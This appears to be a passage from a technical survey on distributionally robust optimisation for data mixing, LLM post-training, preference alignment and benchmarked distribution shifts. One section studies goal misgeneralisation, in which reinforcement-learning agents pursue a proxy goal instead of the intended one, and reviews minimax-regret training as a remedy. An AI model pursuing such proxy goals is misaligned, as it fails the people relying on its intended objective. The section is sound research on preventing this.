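Developers train language models on text from many sources and have to decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the proportions for the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of those sources, and the method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the collection's default mix.
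2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using the reference model's loss on each source as the baseline. A source gains weight when the second model does worse on it than the reference model.
3. Average the weights over the whole of training, and train a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting mix.

The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model predicted held-out text from all 22 sources, which lie inside the set, better than a model trained on the default mix. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was also 6.5 points higher, and it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. These five tasks are not mixtures of the 22 sources, so the guarantee does not cover the gains on them. The large model's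 training minimises the average loss on the new mix, so it is not itself a DRO model.

Later work found DoReMi unreliable. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and compared DoReMi with using equal amounts of each source. DoReMi improved average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three combinations and worsened it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points on the other three. They show that DoReMi's weight updates implicitly assume that training on one source helps only with that source, although it often helps with others. Their comparison used average perplexity, so it does not measure how well DoReMi protects performance on the worst source.

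Other comparisons give mixed results for DoReMi. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a perplexity of 3.30 for DoReMi and 4.13 for an equal mixture on a similar collection, but describes DoReMi's gains as unstable. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), two versions of DoReMi had losses of 1.47 and 2.42 on mathematics at the largest computing budget, while the OLMo sampling baseline had a loss of 1.18. The weights also depend on the size of the small models, and they favoured a different collection of web text when Xie and colleagues used small models with a billion parameters. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues more generally that the results of small experiments on data mixtures do not hold at larger scales.

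### When the worst source keeps changing

After pretraining, developers train a language model further on example answers, on preferences between answers, or on rewards for correct answers. The source on which the model does worst can change many times during this post-training. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 41 changes per thousand steps when training on example answers, 31 with preferences and 20 with rewards.

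They therefore measure the worst source's risk at every step and compare it with the lowest worst-case risk any model could achieve:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\max_k R_k(\theta_t)-\max_k R_k(\theta^*)\right].$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model at step $t$, $\theta^*$ is the group DRO solution, and $k$ runs over the sources. This dynamic regret differs from the regret defined earlier, which subtracts the lowest possible risk in each environment separately. It also differs from an older measure that averages each source's risk over training and then takes the largest average. Suppose the risks of two sources alternate between 0 and 1, so that one is 1 whenever the other is 0. Each source has an average risk of 0.5, but the worst source's risk is 1 at every step.

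The training procedure, DUCB-OGD, scores each source by its recent average loss plus a bonus that grows while the source goes unused, since old losses are a poor guide to the current model's loss. At each step it trains on a batch from the source with the highest score. For $K$ sources and $T$ steps, Zang and colleagues prove that the average regret per step shrinks as $(K/T)^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. No method with the same information can have a better rate in general. The proof requires convex losses, which language models do not have.

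The table compares DUCB-OGD with sampling all sources equally. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training data | Model | Worst source, equal sampling | Worst source, DUCB-OGD | Average, equal sampling | Average, DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Example answers | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Preferences | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
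| Preferences | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Rewards, reasoning puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Rewards, common-sense questions | GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

The preference and reward tests used held-out examples from the training sources, so they lie inside the set of mixtures. The models trained on example answers learned from two parts of an instruction dataset but were tested on two other benchmarks, which lie outside the set. Worst-source gains were smallest for these models, at 1.4 and 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 to 7.0 in the other rows. We would expect this under the closeness assumption, but two models are too few to rule out other differences between the experiments as the cause.

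DUCB-OGD also had the highest worst-source accuracy of the methods tested in five of the six rows. The exception was preference training with Qwen2.5-3B, where a competing method reached 80.3% but first had to train a separate specialist model for each source. DUCB-OGD added almost no running time. Large networks can fit every training example, which makes the group weights irrelevant, but post-training may largely avoid this problem because it shows the model most examples only once.

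### Groups defined by difficulty

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks them. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their problem. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) added group DRO to this method in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They sorted about 14,000 mathematics problems into groups by how often the model had recently found a correct answer in eight attempts. Problems move between groups as the model improves, so the uncertainty set changes during training.

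Panaganti and colleagues tested two versions separately. The first keeps a smoothed average of the loss in each group and gives exponentially more weight to groups with higher losses. The second leaves the weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes for each problem, keeping the average at four. According to the theory, a group whose answers give training signals with four times the variance should get twice as many answers. This makes the updates more precise, but it does not by itself minimise a worst-case risk.

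The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | GRPO | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These improvements are substantial, but they are averages over separate benchmarks, one of which tests science instead of mathematics, and they come from the best checkpoint of each run. A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark measured accuracy on the worst group directly. It was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO over problem classes, and 39.6% with the smoothed version.

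The loss in this method also differs from the error rate. If all of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, each one scores the average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the problem's loss is zero, apart from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The group with the highest loss may therefore contain problems that the model sometimes solves, and early in training the weights favoured groups that were easier than the typical problem's group. In practice the method works as a curriculum that concentrates on what the model can learn next, and it may give little weight to problems far beyond the model's ability.

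### Preferences that differ between people

Preference training trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled to show which answer a person or a scoring program rated higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, without training a separate reward model.

A model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled its training data. This is a conditional shift, because the prompts and answers can stay the same while the labels change. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) put two kinds of ball around the preference data.

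The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty for how quickly the loss changes with the input. Words are discrete, so the program measures how the loss changes with the numerical vectors that represent them, and it keeps the labels fixed. The argument for replacing the Wasserstein ball with this penalty assumes a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so it suits sampling error better than a lasting change in what users want.

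The KL version, KLDPO, gives each pair $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss, $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and $\tau$ is a setting. A smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to pairs with high losses. Since the designer fixes $\tau$ instead of the radius, the size of the ball changes as the losses change.

For a simple class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated parameters approach the robust solution at the rate $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of ordinary DPO, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data rather than four times as much. The proof also assumes that every distribution in the ball contains sufficiently varied pairs of answers.

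They simulated preference shift in two ways:

- **Emotions.** A scoring model rated texts for fear and anger. The researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences that gave fear 90% of the weight and then tested it as the weight moved towards anger. Ordinary DPO did much worse as the preferences changed, while both robust versions stayed stable and beat it under shift.
- **Qualities of an answer.** They trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on preferences based on two equally weighted qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. They then scored its answers on five measures, some of which had played no part in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

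Xu and colleagues did not report whether the test preferences lay inside the balls, so these results show that the methods can help under shift but do not test the guarantee. All the preferences came from scoring models, which may differ from each other in simpler ways than people do.

A third experiment compared KLDPO with DPO on general benchmarks, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. KLDPO scored as much as 0.75 on following instructions, compared with 0.62 for DPO, and as much as 0.24 on mathematics, compared with 0.03. On multi-step reasoning over stories, it scored 0.36 or lower, compared with 0.44 for DPO. These benchmarks do not measure a change in preferences. The tables also omit the model's scores before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved the model's mathematics or merely avoided damage that DPO caused.

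When only preferences change, a ball around the distribution of whole examples can include irrelevant shifts. Suppose 90% of people in the training data prefer the first answer in every pair, and 90% of users prefer the second. The KL divergence between the two populations is 1.76. A ball of that radius also contains every subpopulation that makes up at least 17% of the training data, so the worst case may be an unusual selection of prompts with no change in preferences.

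*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore treats only the labels as uncertain. It argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers, but human preferences remain noisy however much data we collect. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tests this method, called DPO-PRO, with a chi-square set. The researchers took 60,000 comparisons, flipped each preference with a probability of 30% or 60%, trained on the result, and tested against the original preferences. At 60%, every version of DPO-PRO beat both ordinary DPO and an earlier robust method.

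This is a severe test, because if 90% of people prefer an answer, flipping 60% of the labels leaves only 42% in favour of it. By the report's earlier definition, the chi-square set for that pair needs a radius of about 0.47 to include the original preference. But random flips are unlike most real disagreement. *DARC* (2026) cites evidence that annotators disagree systematically, and that a good average score can hide persistent failures for some groups.

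When the groups have labels, group DRO can handle systematic disagreement. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimises the loss of the worst-off group of users. It also gives the model each user's group, so the model can answer groups differently instead of compromising between them. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) constructs three groups of annotators, who prefer detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews. Its group-shift tests change only the groups' shares, so the new preferences are always mixtures of the three.

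*TPO* (2026) allows more kinds of change. Its set lets the groups' shares vary, and it lets both the prompts and the preferences in each group vary within separate limits. This covers a group whose opinions change over time if the designer sets the limits wide enough.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The first section described agents that learned to run to the end of a CoinRun level instead of to the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied whether worst-case training can prevent this kind of failure. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that nearly always works in training.

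Each maze, or level, is an environment. The agent's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the agent's own return. A level distinguishes the two goals if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than some amount $C$ of the true return. Let such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and let all returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems:

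- **Ordinary training can fail.** If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. It falls short of the best true return there by more than $\beta C$.
- **Minimax regret prevents the failure.** If an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution over the levels.

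For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner gets a return of 1 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 0.995. Ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may end with this agent. Minimax regret rules it out, because its regret is 1 in any solvable level where the cheese is elsewhere.

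The second theorem is the DRO guarantee with regret in place of risk. The uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the available levels. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and an agent within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture. Regret matters here because some mazes have no path to the cheese. Every agent gets a return of zero in those mazes, so all agents would score the same on an objective based on the lowest return.

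The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything. Suppose a reward lies behind one of two identical doors, with one level for each position, and the agent may open only one door. Even the best strategy has a regret of 0.5 in at least one of the two levels. Any agent with a regret of at most 0.5 everywhere is therefore minimax optimal, even if it could do much better in other levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can stagnate in this situation because it keeps returning to levels where regret cannot fall further. They propose a stricter objective under which the agent keeps improving in the other levels.

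Researchers approximate minimax regret through unsupervised environment design, in which a program looks for high-regret levels while the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with ordinary training on randomly generated levels. One method stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. The tests used only levels generated to separate the true goal from the proxy. These levels lie inside the set of environments if the generator can produce them.

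In the cheese maze and in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goals. In a third game, where a dish usually marked the cheese, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly in the cheese maze at 1%. ACCEL generalised correctly in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, when the researchers calculated the best possible return in each level exactly.

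Without that calculation, the program has to estimate the best possible return, so it uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. This estimate failed in the game with keys and chests. When chests are rare, an agent seldom achieves a high return by chance, so the estimate is too low and the agent's regret looks small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

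The methods also need a generator that can produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so if the random generator produced none either, there were none to find. When the researchers allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the random generator produced none. The designer does not need to know about the proxy goal in advance, which is an advantage over group DRO with hand-labelled groups.

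Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is still correct in these rare levels. A program can easily check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but human raters can be wrong (see the first section).

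## Comparisons of methods on shifts found in real data

Researchers can also test robust methods on naturally occurring shifts by training models on one population, such as the residents of California, and testing them on another, such as the residents of Puerto Rico. To compare methods fairly, researchers try the same number of settings for each, choose the best settings on held-out data from the training population, and only then test on the second population.

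These studies measure whether a designer who must choose the uncertainty set before deployment gets better results from DRO than from ordinary training. They seldom check whether the second population lies inside that set.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five tabular datasets from US census and traffic records. The August 2025 revision covers 45 methods, 90,000 configurations, eight datasets and 172 pairs of training and target populations. The study found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and the tuning of its settings affected accuracy more than the uncertainty set or its radius did.

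### Dividing a drop in accuracy into its causes

These results are easier to interpret if we know what kind of shift the data contain. The 2023 version used Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), a method from Cai and colleagues that splits a drop in performance into a part due to X-shift and another due to Y|X-shift.

Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ over inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs in the training and target populations, the shared density is

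$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ in the training and target populations. The total change in risk is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{X-shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{Y|X-shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{X-shift}}.$$

The first and last terms change the inputs but keep the relation of outcome to input fixed. The middle term does the opposite.

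In an invented example, 80% of the training population and 20% of the target population are young. The model's error rate rises from 10% in training to 15% in the target for young people, and from 20% to 30% for older people. The shared distribution is half young and half older people.

| Inputs | Relation of outcome to input | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 80% young | Training | 12% |
| Shared, 50% young | Training | 15% |
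| Shared, 50% young | Target | 22.5% |
| Target, 20% young | Target | 27% |

The error rate rises by 15 percentage points. X-shift accounts for 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 of them, and Y|X-shift for the other 7.5.

We can't compute the densities directly when there are many input variables, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which population each input came from. If the two samples are the same size, each training example's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from training. The method needs labelled target data, so it can explain a drop in performance that has already happened but can't predict one.

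The decomposition can suggest a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population. DISDE attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Much of the drop in accuracy between West Virginia and Maryland came from Y|X-shift, because the researchers had left education out of the data. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

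### Shifts in census and traffic data

Liu and colleagues selected seven shifts to represent a range of causes. The table gives the drop in accuracy for a tuned XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from training accuracy across all the configurations they tried. A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Prediction | Training → target | Drop in points | Share due to conditional shift | Fit (R²) |
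|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least \$50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
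| Income of at least \$50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last shift is partly artificial, because the researchers changed the proportions of younger and older people to produce an X-shift. Y|X-shift explains most of the drop in all five moves between places. The fit is also weaker in those five rows, so training accuracy is a less reliable basis for choosing a model for the new place.

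The 2023 version also reports that Y|X-shift explained over half of the drop in 87.2% of the population pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues put the number of such pairs at 169. But the NeurIPS version also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in the seven settings, and no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%, so the percentage may describe a smaller group of badly affected pairs. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of pairs with mainly Y|X-shift as 80%. Both percentages support the claim that Y|X-shift was the main problem in these datasets.

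In the 2023 comparison, DRO methods were competitive on the address, taxi and age shifts but did worse than other methods on the rest. Tree-based models were competitive on six of the seven shifts. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of other models, so they probably did well in the new places because they had fitted the training data better.

### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues trained the income model on 20,000 Californians and tested it on 4,000 people in Puerto Rico, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. To find where the relation between income and the recorded variables had changed, they trained one model on each population, weighting both towards inputs that the populations shared. They then used a small decision tree to describe the people on whom the two models disagreed. These were mostly college graduates in jobs such as management, finance, law and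 education.

Many of these jobs depend on communication. English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, but the dataset did not record how well people spoke English. Liu and colleagues added this variable from the census records. The new model's accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, so the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

An invented example shows why a larger radius can't achieve this. Suppose that among people with a certain census record, 60% have high incomes in California and 30% do in Puerto Rico. A model given only the record must use the same rule in both places. Predicting a high income is wrong 40% of the time in California and 70% in Puerto Rico, while predicting a low income is wrong 60% and 30% of the time. The lowest worst-case error over the two places is 50%, which the model can reach by choosing between the two predictions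 at random with equal probability. Changing the radius can only change which of these predictions the model makes.

Now suppose that 70% of the people who speak English well have high incomes in both places, compared with 20% of the others. Good English speakers make up 80% of this group in California and 20% in Puerto Rico, which gives the overall rates of 60% and 30%. A model given English ability as a variable can predict a high income for good speakers and a low income for the rest. Its error rate is then 28% in California and 22% in Puerto Rico. Adding this variable turns much of the Y|X-shift into an X-shift, which one model can handle.

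Which variable helps depends on where the model is applied. Adding English ability made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues applied the Californian model to South Dakota, where accuracy had fallen by 9.9 points. They also found this variable by studying labelled data from Puerto Rico, which the DRO methods did not have. The case therefore shows what better data can achieve, but it isn't a fair comparison of two methods.

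Adding labelled data on 250 Puerto Ricans to the training set helped more when those people were chosen from the group on which the two models disagreed than when they were chosen at random.

### The type of model and the uncertainty set

In the 2023 comparison, the DRO methods trained neural networks, while the methods for rebalancing groups used XGBoost, so some of the difference in their results may come from the type of model. Namkoong's 2024 slides about the same research programme, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, compare 10,000 DRO models that varied in model type, distance, radius and tuning method. Model type mattered most, and using trees had a much larger effect than the choice of uncertainty set. The effect of the set also differed between predicting income and predicting insurance coverage.

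The slides suggest a reason. Namkoong found that the worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on Californian data did not match real target states. The ball may contain the real target, but training optimises the model against a quite different distribution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, have since published a software library that combines 14 forms of DRO with 9 types of model, which should make it easier to study the effects of the set and the model separately.

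Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a similar result on different data in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy, and tested 19 methods, including chi-square DRO, CVaR, group DRO and IRM, with 100 tuning trials per method on each task. A strong ordinary model lost 34.5 points of accuracy when it predicted pupils' answers at new schools, but only 1.3 points when it predicted incomes in a new region.

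No method consistently did better than the standard tree-based models. Some robust methods had a smaller gap between training and target accuracy, but mainly because they were less accurate on the training population. For example, a method with 75% training accuracy and 70% target accuracy has half the gap of one with 80% and 70%, but is no more accurate on the target population. Gardner and colleagues also ran a few trials that combined robust objectives with newer neural networks, and these did not change the overall conclusion.

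TableShift and the California results seem to conflict, but they measure the relation between training and target accuracy differently. Gardner and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks, some of which are easy in both populations and some hard in both. Liu and colleagues often found a weak relation when comparing models on a single task, which is closer to the choice a designer faces.

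Gardner and colleagues also suggest, as an exploratory finding, that training accuracy and changes in the outcome's frequency explain only part of the drop in performance, and that X-shift may cause much of the rest. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the inputs and changes in the models' predictions. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so we would expect this correlation even if the relationship between inputs and outcome had also changed. The correlation is therefore weak evidence against the Y|X-shifts that Liu and colleagues measured.

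Newer types of model have continued to do well. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular benchmarks, using two scores. TabICL, a model pretrained on many tables, averaged 73.6 and 47.5 without a robust objective, compared with 72.8 and 46.0 for the tree-based CatBoost and 69.1 and 45.6 for CVaR training. CVaR training was about one point better than an ordinary neural network on the second score but three points worse on the first.

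### Artificial and natural changes to images

Researchers often test image classifiers on altered photographs because these are easy to make. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether robustness to such alterations carries over to unaltered photographs. It evaluates 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial alterations. The natural conditions included a new test set collected in the same way as the original (ImageNetV2) and photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet).

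Classifiers that are more accurate on the original test are usually more accurate on the new photographs too. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is a classifier's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy expected from its original score. Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the original test usually score 70% on the new one. A classifier that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new one then has an effective robustness of 5 points. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is how much the robust method changes a model's accuracy on the new test.

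Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and similar changes, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Most robust training methods gave little or no benefit on the natural shifts. Training on much larger datasets was the main exception, but at best it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one model trained on 300 million images gained no effective robustness.

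The study contained no models that their makers described as DRO, but it did contain adversarially trained models, whose objective is the worst case over a type-∞ Wasserstein ball. When the test used the worst frame from a short stretch of video, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. Consecutive frames differ only slightly, so this natural shift resembles the small changes that the ball allows. Although these models lost less accuracy between the two tests than comparable ordinary models, they started with lower accuracy, and on the worst frames they were still less accurate by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points.

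On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects, an adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. That model also had a component that removes noise from its features, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. Protection against small pixel changes can also help under a natural shift, but Taori and colleagues found no general rule for when it does.

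Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of artificial changes matters. They sorted 40 kinds of change into six categories, such as blurs and colour distortions, according to whether training on one kind also helped with another. They then used 21 networks to measure how well robustness to different selections of these changes predicted robustness to natural shifts.

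Six changes drawn from two categories had an average correlation of 0.70 with robustness on ObjectNet. Taking one change from each of the six categories raised this to 0.76, and taking three from each raised it to 0.80. These figures are much higher than Taori's, but we can't compare them directly because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy instead of effective robustness. Their results show that a varied set of artificial changes is a better test than a narrow one, but not that training against those changes would protect a model from natural shifts.

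### New hospitals, cameras and drawing styles

Group DRO and IRM need several training environments, and two well-known benchmarks provide them. One is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which now has ten datasets from practical applications. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue images from a new hospital and identifying animals in photographs from cameras in new locations.

WILDS distinguishes two kinds of test, and this distinction closely matches whether the closeness assumption holds for group DRO. In subpopulation shift, the test groups also occur in training but in different proportions, so the test distribution is a mixture of training groups. In domain generalisation, the test environments are new and may not resemble any mixture of the training environments.

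CivilComments is an example of subpopulation shift. According to the Stanford AI Lab, standard models for detecting toxic comments do well on average but may flag harmless comments that mention Black people. In a comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO clearly beat ERM on this dataset's worst group.

For animal photographs from new cameras, HyperAI's *Image Classification On Iwildcam2020 Wilds* lists accuracies of 71.6% for ERM, 72.7% for group DRO and 73.3% for CORAL, which makes features from different environments more alike. Group DRO beats ERM by 1.1 points, compared with 8.6 on CivilComments. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different measures, but it is consistent with group DRO helping most when the test is a mixture of its groups. Across WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that existing robust methods did not close the performance gap between training and test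 environments.

A later version of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight datasets, which lets a method learn from the target's inputs. Cai and colleagues used DISDE to investigate why one such method, DANN, did no better than ERM on satellite photographs from later years. DANN learns features that look alike in the training and target data. This reduced the loss from changes in the features (X-shift), but made the relation between features and labels change more between the two populations (Y|X-shift).

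*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which combines seven image datasets. In PACS, one of these datasets, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three environments and test on the fourth, repeating this for each test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings, because a designer will have no labelled data from the new environment. In the published version, they compared 14 methods, including group DRO and IRM, under equal conditions. None beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one point on average.

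Later results on DomainBed are more varied. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes combining models, through ensembles or weight averaging, as generally better than ERM, though each combination needed 18 trained models. Neither SAGM nor combining models optimises for the worst case over environments.

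Some gains depend on how much of the network researchers train. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its new method when only the final part of the network is trainable. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. This result comes from a single, easy test environment, but it suggests that gains measured on fixed features may disappear in ordinary use.

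All these benchmarks contain shifts that their makers selected. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if strong ordinary models lost significant accuracy, and Koh and colleagues mention other datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable drop. We can therefore use the benchmarks to compare methods on harmful shifts, but not to estimate how often real shifts are harmful.

### Is the comparison fair to DRO?

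A model that scores 70% in every state has the same average accuracy as one that scores 80% in half of them and 60% in the other half, but the first is 10 points more accurate in the worst states. Equal average accuracy therefore does not refute DRO. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly notes that comparing methods on DomainBed only by their average can mislead.

Some studies have measured the worst case, with mixed results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports accuracy in four image environments. Group DRO was less accurate than ERM both in each method's worst environment (70.0% against 71.1%) and on average (77.9% against 78.6%). Gardner, Popović and Schmidt evaluated more than 340,000 configurations on eight tabular datasets and found that tree-based models did well on subgroups, even compared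 with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

Namkoong describes DRO in slides as unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, although KL-based DRO improved that accuracy for insurance coverage. Tree-based models trained on the worst-case distribution from KL-based DRO also did better in the worst of 50 states, but much worse across the states overall. Namkoong considers DRO useful when a few variables describe the real shift well, as with differences between demographic groups.

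A more practical objection is that these comparisons choose a method's settings on data from the training population, which cannot show how large a radius the shift requires. When Liu and colleagues instead chose settings with a small labelled sample from Puerto Rico, DRO methods improved markedly, but tree-based models also improved substantially.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) found that specialised methods gained only marginally over ERM, and argues that limited tuning handicaps every method equally. This is a good argument if the problem is too few trials, but less convincing if the problem is a lack of information about the target, because DRO, unlike ERM, has a radius to set.

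Tuning on target data can also make a method look better than it would be in practice. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports consistent gains over ERM on real datasets, but its validation data come from the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that test information can leak into DomainBed even under the standard procedure, if researchers have used test results to decide which settings to search. It also objects that researchers may choose different settings for each test environment, whereas a deployed model must work in all of them.

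A designer who has labelled target data may have a better use for them than choosing a radius. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 22 methods, five of them forms of DRO, on 7,650 shifts from one US state to another. Their own method writes each census record as a sentence, uses a language model to turn the sentence into numbers, and trains a small neural network on those numbers.

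One study compared two ways of using labelled data from 64 people in the new state. The first used all 64 to choose settings, and the second used 32 to choose settings and 32 for further training. The second way gave significantly better results for predicting changes of address and insurance coverage. For insurance, it raised performance by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 hardest transfers between states, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550.

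Even without labels from the new population, a designer may know which variables are likely to change and can restrict the uncertainty set to shifts in those variables. Namkoong tried this for the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relation between income and insurance coverage changed most. The results varied a lot with the choice of variables, so this approach also depends on knowing something about the new population.

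## Measurements of how real populations and deployments differ from training data

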